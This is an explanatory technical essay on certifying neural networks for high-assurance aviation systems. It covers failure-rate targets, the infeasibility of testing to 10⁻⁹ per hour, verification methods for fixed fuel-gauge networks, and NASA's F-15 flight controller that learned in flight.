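# Dependability Engineering for Neural Networks in High-Assurance Systems

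## What high-assurance engineering requires, and why neural networks do not fit it

Dependability engineering is the set of methods engineers use to build systems that people can rely on, and to justify that reliance to someone else, usually a regulator. It matters most in aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and spacecraft, where one failure can kill many people. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers called weights, and very little from written instructions. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are close enough to the right answers on a set of examples. A fixed network keeps its weights after training, while an online-learning network continues to adjust them in operation.

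Neural networks can do some things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image, so engineers want to use them. But it is hard to show that a network is fit for critical use, because the established methods start from a detailed written specification of what the software must do, and most of that specification does not exist for a network.

### From fault to failure

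*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Dependability has five attributes: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity (no improper alteration of the system) and maintainability (the capacity for repair and change). The paper also gives a more practical test: whether the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than people can accept.

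In dependability engineering, a fault is a cause, such as a wrong constant in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong service that reaches the user, and many errors never lead to one. Suppose a programmer types the wrong constant into an aircraft's braking routine, which uses that constant only on wet runways. The fault lies dormant until the aircraft lands on a wet runway and the routine computes the wrong brake pressure, which is an error. If nothing downstream catches the error, the aircraft brakes too weakly, which is a failure.

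A program can also cause a failure while meeting its specification exactly, if the specification is wrong. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are right.

The most important distinction for what follows is between physical faults and design faults. Physical faults occur when hardware wears out, breaks or is struck by a stray particle. They occur at random, and more or less independently in separate boxes with separate power supplies, so engineers can measure the rate for one part and then install spares. A design fault is present from the first day in every copy. Software has only design faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center remark that software reliability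 is in one sense meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect. But they go on to explain that a program receives an unpredictable stream of inputs, and some fraction of them triggers the fault. If that fraction is p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fixed network fits this description. Its bad weights are design faults, identical in every copy, and its failures look random only because its inputs look random. The value of p depends on both the network and its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it will receive in use, so p changes when the airports, the weather or the camera change.

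### Assurance levels and the figure of 10⁻⁹

Aviation regulators tie the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it would do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for large aircraft, sorts the effects of failures into five classes. DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, gives each class a letter, called the assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work on software whose failure could have that effect.

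| Worst effect | What it means | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
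| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | on the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The FAA first assigned numbers to these classes in 1982, when aircraft systems had become too complicated for engineers to judge their redundancy by inspection. It still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. Under a second rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, regardless of the calculated numbers.

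The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. Assuming a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, the probability of one such failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. They find the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. Like Butler and Finelli, they question whether anyone could ever know that a system meets it.

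### How long a test would have to run

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, that the trials are independent, and that engineers run N of them without a failure. A system that really had failure probability p would survive such a run with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true figure is no worse than p, the engineers need a run so long that a system as bad as p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

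(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. Hence N must be at least about 3/p.

If each trial is one hour of flight and the target failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test needs 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. By the same formula, a more realistic test of one unit running continuously for a year without failure supports a claim of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That rate is low enough for a minor failure condition but not for a major one, and it is more than five powers of ten above the limit for a catastrophic one.

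The formula also requires that the test inputs follow the operational profile, that someone or something recognise any wrong output, and that the system stay the same throughout. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so only another long failure-free run restores confidence. Retraining a network may change every weight at once, which makes it a very large repair.

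Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation, which updates a stated prior belief with data. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run failure-free for another 1,000.

### Three attempts at a shortcut

Butler and Finelli set a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one test unit, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They then examine ways engineers had hoped to shorten the testing time.

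Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers have already found and repaired, but they do not make it practical to reach the target by debugging. Butler and Finelli took published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data set, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

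Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in an industrial command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved, and by the 130th it was 70 times. This happens because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the ones that rarely cause failures remain. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

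Faster testing helps in principle. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. But a flight control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, and checking each answer may take longer than producing it. Computers have since become much cheaper. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very large simulated tests are now feasible, but observe that the doubt then concerns the simulator and the method for deciding which outputs are correct.

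Redundancy was the most attractive idea because it works so well for hardware. In software, three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly probability of such a failure could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

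The evidence goes against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found so many coincident failures that they rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, diverse versions still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict.

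Butler and Finelli see two choices for an engineer who accepts this and must still certify an aircraft, and they like neither. The engineer can lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up measuring reliability. Civil aviation gave up measuring software reliability, while the British nuclear industry lowered the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini report that the industry's guidelines did not credit safety-critical software with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, which forces designers to add separate protection.

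### Assurance by process

The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible and allows "development assurance" instead. This is planned, systematic work to give confidence that developers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. For software, the FAA points applicants to DO-178. The committee behind DO-178 had considered numerical targets for software and dropped them. In a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the committee judged that no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough for certification.

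DO-178C, the edition of 2011, leads developers through a chain of work, with more of it at the higher levels:

- They turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, and refine these into low-level ones, so detailed that a programmer can write the code from them directly.
- They record traceability in both directions. Every requirement leads to the code that implements it, and every piece of code leads back to a requirement.
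- They write tests from the requirements, without looking to the code for the expected answers.
- They measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B every decision must also go both ways. At level A each condition inside a decision must be seen to change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage.

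Here, coverage is a check on the other steps. If the tests satisfy every requirement but some code has still not run, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

None of this yields a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summarized the position as demanding a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later admitted that some people called this paraphrase a caricature. For process evidence, they calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that it fails on the next project is still one in twelve.

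Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-delusion. Others cite the 1993 argument in defence of DO-178, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it was right to certify software without that demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it. They accept good process as evidence because it raises the probability that the software contains no relevant fault at all, but they complain that the industry has collected little data on the size of that increase.

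### A two-unit network under the same rules

A small example shows where a neural network breaks this chain. Suppose the requirement is that an aircraft shall alert its pilots when two airspeed sensors, A and B, differ by more than 10 knots. A programmer can implement this in one line: alert if A − B > 10 or B − A > 10. Both comparisons and the constant 10 trace back to words in the requirement. Level A coverage requires three tests, one with A much higher, one with B much higher and one with the two equal. If the tester forgets the case where B is higher, the coverage tool reports that the second comparison never changed the result.

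Now suppose that engineers train a network with two internal units on recorded flights at 140 to 160 knots, and that training ends with these (invented) weights:

- h₁ = max(0, 1.02A − 0.98B − 6)
- h₂ = max(0, −1.02A + 0.98B + 6)
- alert if h₁ + h₂ > 10

Between 140 and 160 knots this network performs very well, and its alert threshold is never wrong by more than 0.4 knots. But the values 1.02 and 6 cannot be traced to anything in the requirement. Training produced them because together they made the outputs fit the examples, and 1.02 is neither right nor wrong on its own. An engineer could write a low-level requirement that "the unit shall multiply A by 1.02", but this would only copy the implementation, and a reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

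Code coverage suits neural networks even less well. The code multiplies, adds, cuts off negative sums at zero and compares, so a single test executes every line. With A at 160 and B at 140, one internal sum is 20 and the other is −20, so that test covers both outcomes of the cut-off step. A second test, with both sensors at 150, produces no alert, so the two tests also cover both outcomes of the final comparison. There are no compound conditions, so these tests satisfy even the level A criterion. Neither test has B above A, and a coverage report would not show that this case is missing. A network with a million weights can run through the same few lines of code in a loop, and full coverage of those lines would show equally little about whether it had been tested adequately.

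The network fails at cruising speed. When both sensors read 450 knots, h₁ is 12 and the pilots get an alert, although the sensors agree. When A reads 450 and B reads 470, h₂ is 7.6 and the pilots get no alert, although the sensors disagree by 20 knots. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the weights contain a fault that lay dormant at low speed, the value 12 is an error, and the false alert is a failure. An investigator could equally call the recording campaign that stopped at 160 knots the fault, since their definition covers any cause the investigator settles on.

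Testing or algebra would have exposed the problem in this example, but both depend on the task being small and well specified. A competent tester would have tried 450 knots, because the requirement sets no limit on speed. Algebra would have shown that the network alerts when A − B + 0.04 × (A + B)/2 − 6 is above 10 or below −10. That algebra covers at most four combinations of on and off for two units, but up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, for a hundred. Nobody needs a network to compare two sensors. Engineers use one when they cannot write the comparison down, as with the runway in the camera image. They then have no low-level requirement to test against and no obvious list of conditions, like high speed, that the training data might have missed.

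The statistics, by contrast, apply equally to a network and a hand-written program, because the 3/p formula needs only inputs and judged outputs. A network whose failure would be minor needs about 3,000 representative hours without failure, which is feasible. But networks lack the second kind of evidence, which developers of ordinary software rely on when the required number of hours is too large to test. Critics doubted the strength of that evidence even for ordinary software.

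### What engineers can put in its place

Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The limits of testing make it appealing. NASA's Langley group reasoned that because a reliability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ cannot be measured, developers must use the most rigorous methods available, which are formal methods. Butler and Finelli are more cautious. They argue that no experiment can show that formal verification is more reliable than redundant software at such levels, so the choice between them must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

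A proof also concerns a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the real system may differ from that description. For neural networks, even finding a property to prove is difficult. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists two problems, poor scalability and the lack of any analytical form for properties that depend on meaning, such as "this is a runway". Even a provable property may be too narrow if it is open-loop, meaning that it concerns one output of the network. A closed-loop property covers what the whole aircraft does over time as the network repeatedly acts on it.

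Runtime assurance uses a simpler, verified monitor that checks the network during operation and switches to a backup when a safety limit is near. The strongest evidence then needs to cover only the monitor and the backup. Littlewood and Strigini recommended making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system long before neural networks were the concern. The weakness of this approach is that the monitor must detect problems during operation without a correct answer to compare with the network's output.

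Engineers can also narrow the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The two-unit network would be acceptable in a domain of 140 to 160 knots if something reliable switched it off outside that range. Speed is easy to check, but it is much harder to decide whether a camera image resembles the training images closely enough.

A safety case combines such pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation bodies are also drafting rules for machine learning based on learning assurance. This is planned work that gives confidence in the data, the training and the trained network where nobody can trace requirements to lines of code. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record followed by a long failure-free test justifies only modestly more confidence than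 either alone, and that engineers who combine such evidence informally tend to claim too much for it.

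## An aircraft fuel gauge and NASA's early contracts for verifying fixed networks

An aircraft fuel gauge calculates how much fuel is in a tank from sensors that do not measure the quantity directly. A pressure sensor, for example, responds to the height of the fuel above it, which changes when the aircraft pitches or rolls or when the wings bend under load. Tank shapes are too irregular for a simple formula, so engineers calculate fuel quantities in advance from a geometric model of the tank and store them in a lookup table. In flight, the software finds the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

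Such tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. A table with 20 values for each of five inputs has 3.2 million entries, while a network with five inputs and one layer of 20 internal units has only 141 weights. Around 2000, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer in Goodrich's fuel systems business in Vermont, proposed replacing the table with a small fixed network. *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, US patent 6,473,746, which he filed in 1999, describes a way to verify it.

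Zakrzewski argued that neural networks had a reputation for unpredictability because people confused training with operation. Training can produce different weights each time, but a fixed network is ordinary arithmetic and always gives the same output for the same input. How the weights were produced therefore does not matter, as long as engineers can establish what the finished function does. He claimed that certifying a fixed network should be no more difficult than certifying a lookup table. He excluded networks that continue to learn in flight, which he accepted could become unstable.

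NASA paid for similar work. NASA Langley's *Formal Methods* page lists an Aviation Safety Program contract with Goodrich and Barron Associates, a research company in Virginia, for verification methods that could support the certification of "non-adaptive neural nets" (fixed networks) on military and commercial aircraft. The page does not give the contract's value or dates. In a paper linked to the contract, *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (2002), Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski extended the approach to multilayer networks whose units compute polynomials, again as replacements for lookup tables. They reported that the FAA was qualifying a software tool built on these methods for verifying flight control networks.

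### Bounding the error between grid points

The method, which Zakrzewski also presented in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), starts with a grid of test points covering the whole permitted range of inputs. At each point x, engineers record the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x), where f(x) is the network's output and φ(x) is the table's. These tests don't cover the points in between, where the error could in principle be much larger.

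A limit on how steeply the error can change closes the gap. A Lipschitz constant K is a number such that, for any two inputs a and b,

|e(a) − e(b)| ≤ K × (distance from a to b).

Engineers can use the weights and the table to calculate K, a limit on how fast the error can change. When the input moves by one unit of distance, the output of an internal unit changes by at most the length of its input weight vector times the steepest slope of its non-linear function (1 for the common S-shaped function tanh). Multiplying this by the size of the unit's output weight and summing over all internal units gives a limit for the network. The differences between neighbouring entries give a limit for the table. The error cannot change faster than the sum of these two limits, so that sum can serve as K.

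Now suppose there are n inputs and the grid has spacing h in every direction. The point farthest from any grid point is the centre of a cell, at a distance of h√n/2. Hence, for every x in the range,

|e(x)| ≤ (largest error at any grid point) + K × h√n/2.

With two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.01 and K = 5, the second term is 5 × 0.01 × 1.414/2, or about 0.035. If the largest error at the roughly 10,000 grid points is 0.01, the error is at most 0.045 anywhere in the input range. A finite number of tests therefore proves a bound for infinitely many inputs, which ordinary testing cannot do. But most of the 0.045 comes from the second term, which allows for untested points, and making that term ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many tests.

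The patent also contains a tighter bound. The simple K is pessimistic because it is calculated as if all the internal units were at their steepest together, and because it adds the slopes of the network and the table, which nearly cancel if the network follows the table closely. Zakrzewski therefore calculates the slope of the error at each corner of a cell and uses a Lipschitz constant only to limit how fast that slope can change. Suppose that in the same example the slope at the corners is never above 0.2 and changes by at most 50 per unit of distance. His formula then adds about 0.004 to the average error at the corners, while his simpler formula, which uses only K, would add 0.043.

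A practical fuel gauge receives noisy sensor readings, which may include pressures, temperatures, accelerations and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses. Zakrzewski therefore lays the grid over the physical state of the tank, such as its attitude and fuel height, and uses a simulation to calculate the sensor readings and true fuel quantity for each state. Noise can then increase the network's error by at most the largest noise magnitude multiplied by the network's Lipschitz constant. The test measures error only against the simulation, so if the simulated tank has the wrong shape, the network will learn that shape and still pass. Zakrzewski acknowledged that the simulation and the physical sensors might need certification too.

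### The cost of more inputs

The number of grid points rises exponentially with the number of inputs. At 100 points per input, two inputs need 10⁴ tests, four need 10⁸ and eight need 10¹⁶. In *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004), a European patent application, Zakrzewski worked out the cost of a coarser grid with only 20 intervals per input, on a computer that runs 20 million tests a second:

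| Inputs | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 × 10⁶ | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Even with only five inputs, a spacing of 0.05 and K = 5, the simple bound adds 0.28 to the worst grid error. That is more than a quarter of the full range if the output also runs from 0 to 1. Engineers would have to use the tighter formula, a finer grid or both. Zakrzewski gave 10⁶ to 10⁷ as the typical number of test points for a fuel gauge.

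### Random tests instead of a grid

Zakrzewski's alternative, also described in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), is to fix an acceptable error in advance and test the network at randomly chosen points. If the error is acceptable in all M tests, the failure-free testing formula from the previous section gives an upper bound on p, the probability that the error at a random point is too large. The formula does not depend on the number of input variables, so a network with 200 needs no more tests than one with two.

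Zakrzewski asked for much higher confidence than the usual 95%. A network with a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁹ should have at most one chance in a billion of passing, which raises the required number of tests from 3/p to about 20.7/p, or 2.07 × 10¹⁰. He calculated that these would take less than six hours at a microsecond each. His method needs relatively few tests because a single failure rejects the network. The standard formula for estimating a probability by random sampling allows for any number of failures, and would require about 10¹⁹ tests, taking more than 300,000 years at the same speed.

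The six hours correspond to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per calculation, but aviation requirements apply per flight hour. A gauge that updates ten times a second makes 36,000 calculations an hour, so the target per calculation becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. (The application prints 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, which is too large by a factor of ten.) Meeting this target at the same level of confidence takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ tests, or 24 years on one processor, which is still feasible if the tests are divided among several thousand processors.

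Zakrzewski pointed out that other parts of the system may filter out a single wrong reading. If it took three wrong readings in a row to cause harm, and the three were independent, a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per calculation would be low enough. But he also explained that the readings would not be independent, because the state of a fuel tank changes little in the tenth of a second between them. If one reading's inputs fall in a region where the network fails, the next reading's inputs probably will too.

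The more fundamental drawback is the loss of certainty, since any number of random tests can miss a small region of bad inputs. Zakrzewski expected regulators used to deterministic software verification to resist random testing for this reason. He argued that aerospace engineers already use random simulations to check control algorithms that are too complicated to analyse, and that the simulation only approximates the aircraft, so a further one-in-a-billion uncertainty would change little. He also argued that a network that estimates fuel can be regarded as a virtual sensor, whose occasional wrong output resembles the random noise of a physical sensor.

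The comparison with sensor noise is the weakest of these. Noise varies from moment to moment and from one sensor to the next, while a fixed network's mistakes come from design faults, so they recur in the same conditions and in every copy. The random points must also follow the operational profile. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) object that if the sampling distribution is even slightly wrong, the assurance no longer holds. Zakrzewski answered this kind of objection by saying that every statistical reliability calculation in aircraft certification assumes some distribution. This is true, but a region that the testers sampled once in a billion points may be one where a particular airline flies every day.

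### A proof without the fine grid

Sidrane and her colleagues at Stanford University returned to the fuel gauge with a method that gives a guarantee without testing points one by one. NASA's University Leadership Initiative partly funded the work. Their network is an inverse model that works backwards from measurements to the state that produced them. It estimates the mass of fuel from nine pressure sensor readings and three accelerations, using layers of 64, 32 and 12 units. The forward model calculates the sensor readings from fuel mass, roll, pitch and outside air pressure.

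They express the network and the forward model together as one mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in the network outputs t = max(0, x). If x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear constraints and one variable z, which must be 0 or 1, reproduce the unit exactly:

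- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ x
- t ≤ u × z
- t ≤ x − l × (1 − z)

When z is 1, these constraints force t to equal x, and when z is 0, they force t to be 0. The 108 units have up to 2¹⁰⁸ on/off combinations, but a solver can rule out large groups of them without checking each one.

The forward model contains sines, cosines and products, which are not linear. Sidrane and colleagues enclose each of these curves between straight-line segments above and below it. These bounds allow every reading the forward model could produce within the stated ranges, plus a few it could not. The solver then searches for the largest difference between the true and the estimated fuel mass. Because of the extra readings, the answer may be higher than the true maximum, but it cannot be lower.

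The researchers still used part of the old method. No formula was available for the height of fuel at each sensor, so they took the heights from tables calculated from a computer model of the tank and treated these tables as correct. They had to solve a separate problem for each of the tables' 7,488 cells, which took 1.52 hours in total on 148 processor cores.

The verified worst error was about 15%, and most cells had a worst error of between 5% and 10%. The proof established how accurate the gauge was, but the researchers suggested that the network might need retraining. They also drew 63,000 random samples at each fuel level, and the largest errors they found were well below the verified limits. To see which figure was misleading, they ran the solver's worst cases through the original forward model, without the straight-line approximation. The errors were almost as large as the limits,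 so the random samples had missed real errors. This is a good reason not to treat the worst error in a random sample as the worst possible, but it does not refute Zakrzewski's randomised method, which estimates how often errors exceed a limit.

The guarantee also has gaps. The researchers limited each of the twelve noise variables to three standard deviations, which covers 99.73% of the probability for one variable and 0.9973¹², or 96.81%, for all twelve. The proof does not apply to the other 3.19%. If the noise were independent from reading to reading, a gauge updating ten times a second would leave the proven range about once every three seconds. Most of those readings would probably be fine, but covering all but one in a billion would require allowing for noise of about 6.5 standard deviations, which would raise the verified error. The model also fixes the total acceleration at 10 m/s²,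 close to gravity, so the proof does not cover steep turns or turbulence.

Sidrane and colleagues say that their method would not scale to networks with a million or more parameters. Theirs has about 3,300.

### Is a fixed network as easy to certify as a table?

Zakrzewski's claim is largely right for the case he had in mind. The lookup table gives the right answer for every permitted input, so it supplies the detailed requirement that networks usually lack. Nobody needs to explain individual weights if the network's output stays within a stated distance of the table's for all of those inputs, because regulators already accept the table.

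Even then, the table has some advantages over the network. An engineer can trace each table entry to a calculation about the tank and correct it without affecting distant entries. An interpolated value always lies between the entries around it, so engineers can read the table's highest and lowest outputs directly, as Zakrzewski noted. With a network, they must calculate these limits and repeat the whole test after any retraining.

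The argument also works for only a narrow range of problems. The reference has to be small enough to check exhaustively on the ground but large enough to be worth replacing in the air. Fuel gauging fits, and so do the tables that engineers later used for collision avoidance. With ten or twenty inputs, building a full table is as impractical as testing the grid. A simulation can replace the table, but then the certification effort moves to the simulation. A task like finding a runway in an image has no reference function.

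In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly of the University of York were much more pessimistic than Zakrzewski. They saw "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks, which typically limited them to advisory roles in safety-critical work. This seems fair for networks in general, although the grid method is a partial exception. In 2022, Sidrane and colleagues still wrote that FAA certification requirements had largely kept neural networks off aircraft because good ways to verify them were lacking.

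Galois, a software company in Oregon, announced that it had won a NASA small-business award to work on the wider problem of applying formal verification to machine learning. According to the published part of the abstract, frequent minor failures are acceptable in casual computing but not in critical systems, and NASA's software could benefit greatly from machine learning if developers could verify what the learning algorithms produced. Galois planned to use model checking, which automatically searches the possible states of a system for violations of a stated property. The announcement gives no date or amount, but its position among the company's other posts suggests that it dates from between about 2009 and 2012. Searches found neither a NASA record of the award nor a published result, so the project's outcome is unclear. In a later article, *Formal methods + AI*, Galois wrote that the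 vast majority of machine learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification".

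## NASA's F-15 with a network that learned in flight

The methods for verifying a fuel gauge assume that a network's weights stay fixed after testing, but in the same years NASA was building networks whose weights changed in flight. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable by letting the controls adjust themselves after a failure, such as a jammed control surface. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, who were pilots and engineers on the project, write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who have landed severely damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky. The team hoped that adaptive control would reduce the need for both.

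The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. It had canards (small extra surfaces ahead of the wings) and no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. In the project's first generation, a pre-trained network estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to inputs such as a control surface movement. According to Tech Briefs, the control law used these estimates to calculate its gains (the factors by which it multiplies each signal) in real time. Early versions also included a second network that learned online. FlightGlobal reported 15 early flights in four weeks, after which NASA said the system had worked extremely well, apart from overshooting slightly in pitch.

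The second generation, which NASA flew in 2006, worked without the estimates. According to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, engineers call it "direct adaptive" because it reduces the difference between the desired and actual response without identifying the cause.

### From the stick to the control surfaces

The controller turns a movement of the stick into commands for the control surfaces in four steps:

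- A reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond. In roll, if the pilot moves the stick by an amount s and holds it, the desired roll rate after t seconds is K × s × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). Engineers choose K for the final roll rate and τ for how quickly the aircraft reaches it.
- Error feedback compares this with the measured response. It adds a correction based on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.
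- The network calculates a further correction, which the controller subtracts. The result is the commanded acceleration, c.
- Dynamic inversion works out which surface positions should produce c. It uses a simplified model in which the aircraft's acceleration is Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's state and u the surface positions, so that u = B⁻¹(c − Ax).

A jammed control surface makes the matrix B inaccurate, and damage that changes the aircraft's stability does the same to A. The error feedback can correct for moderate inaccuracies in either matrix, and NASA added the network to handle larger ones. The full scheme applied only to pitch and roll. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe the yaw controller as classical in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*. Bomben and colleagues explain that engineers first used dynamic inversion for yaw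 too, but it worsened the unwanted coupling between axes after an asymmetric failure.

NASA used a sigma-pi network, which multiplies inputs together and takes a weighted sum of the products. Two inputs a and b would give the terms 1, a, b and ab. Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that NASA left out products such as ab, partly to make the effect of each input easier to analyse. This left three weighted sums, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. It is barely a neural network in the usual sense, because it has no internal layer and no non-linear function. Each weight acts like an ordinary gain, so engineers could say what it did, which is rarely possible with a trained network. But nobody could know in advance what values the weights would take.

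### How the weights change

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule. In simpler notation, and with the damping term in its standard form, it is:

change in w = −G × (e × b + L × |e| × w) × dt

Here w is a weight, b is the input it multiplies, e is the error signal, G sets the speed of learning and L sets the damping. The time step dt is 0.0125 seconds, so the weights can change 80 times a second.

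If the pilot pulls the nose up and the aircraft responds too weakly, e and b are both positive, and the first term makes w more negative. This strengthens the command because the controller subtracts the network's output. With one of the two tail surfaces jammed, a pitch command produces only half the expected turning effect, so the controller would need to double the command, which requires a weight of −1. NASA capped this weight at −0.5. Ignoring the other weights and the error feedback, that multiplies the command by 1.5 and restores three quarters of the normal effect. The weight reached its cap in flight, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a more negative limit might have improved pitch control.

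The second term pulls the weight back towards zero. For a steady input, the two terms cancel when the size of w equals the size of b divided by L, so the weight cannot grow without limit. This limit does not show whether the aircraft is stable with that weight.

The rule also ignored errors below certain thresholds, called dead zones, so that the network would not constantly adjust to small errors. Engineers set these thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator.

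### The 2002 guide to verification

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, had written guidance with such flight control systems in mind. They kept NASA's ordinary software standards and added checks for networks at each stage of development. For a pre-trained network, they asked engineers to:

- specify the learning algorithm, the layout of the network, the range of the training data, the acceptable error and the rule for stopping the training;
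- fix the weights after training, then test the network on separate data and record the average and extreme errors;
- analyse how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the inputs;
- check that the weights do not change when someone loads them into the aircraft's computer;
- test the whole system in increasingly realistic simulators, including with failures and with pilots.

They warned that a low mean squared error does not show that training was adequate over the whole range of flight conditions. They accepted traditional testing for the code itself.

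This procedure requires the weights to become final at some point, which never happens in an online-learning network. Mackall and colleagues acknowledged that their guide did not cover such networks comprehensively and that NASA was still researching how to verify them. They covered only the type used in the early versions of the project. For that type, they suggested comparing different versions of the software, inspecting plots of the output, and checking the boundaries between the regions into which the network divides its inputs. They also asked engineers to measure how long an online-learning network takes to adapt. These checks are useful but cover only the learning histories that engineers try.

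Statistical testing has the same problem, because it also requires a system that does not change. Engineers can meet this condition by treating the learning rule as the fixed system and the whole history of a flight as a single input. They then need a representative sample of failures, manoeuvres and pilots' reactions, which is much harder to obtain than a representative sample of sensor readings.

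The guide also called for stability proofs, which do not need fixed weights, and reported that the project planned to use Lyapunov's method. In this method, engineers look for a function of the system's state that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. If they find one, the system must approach the desired state, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

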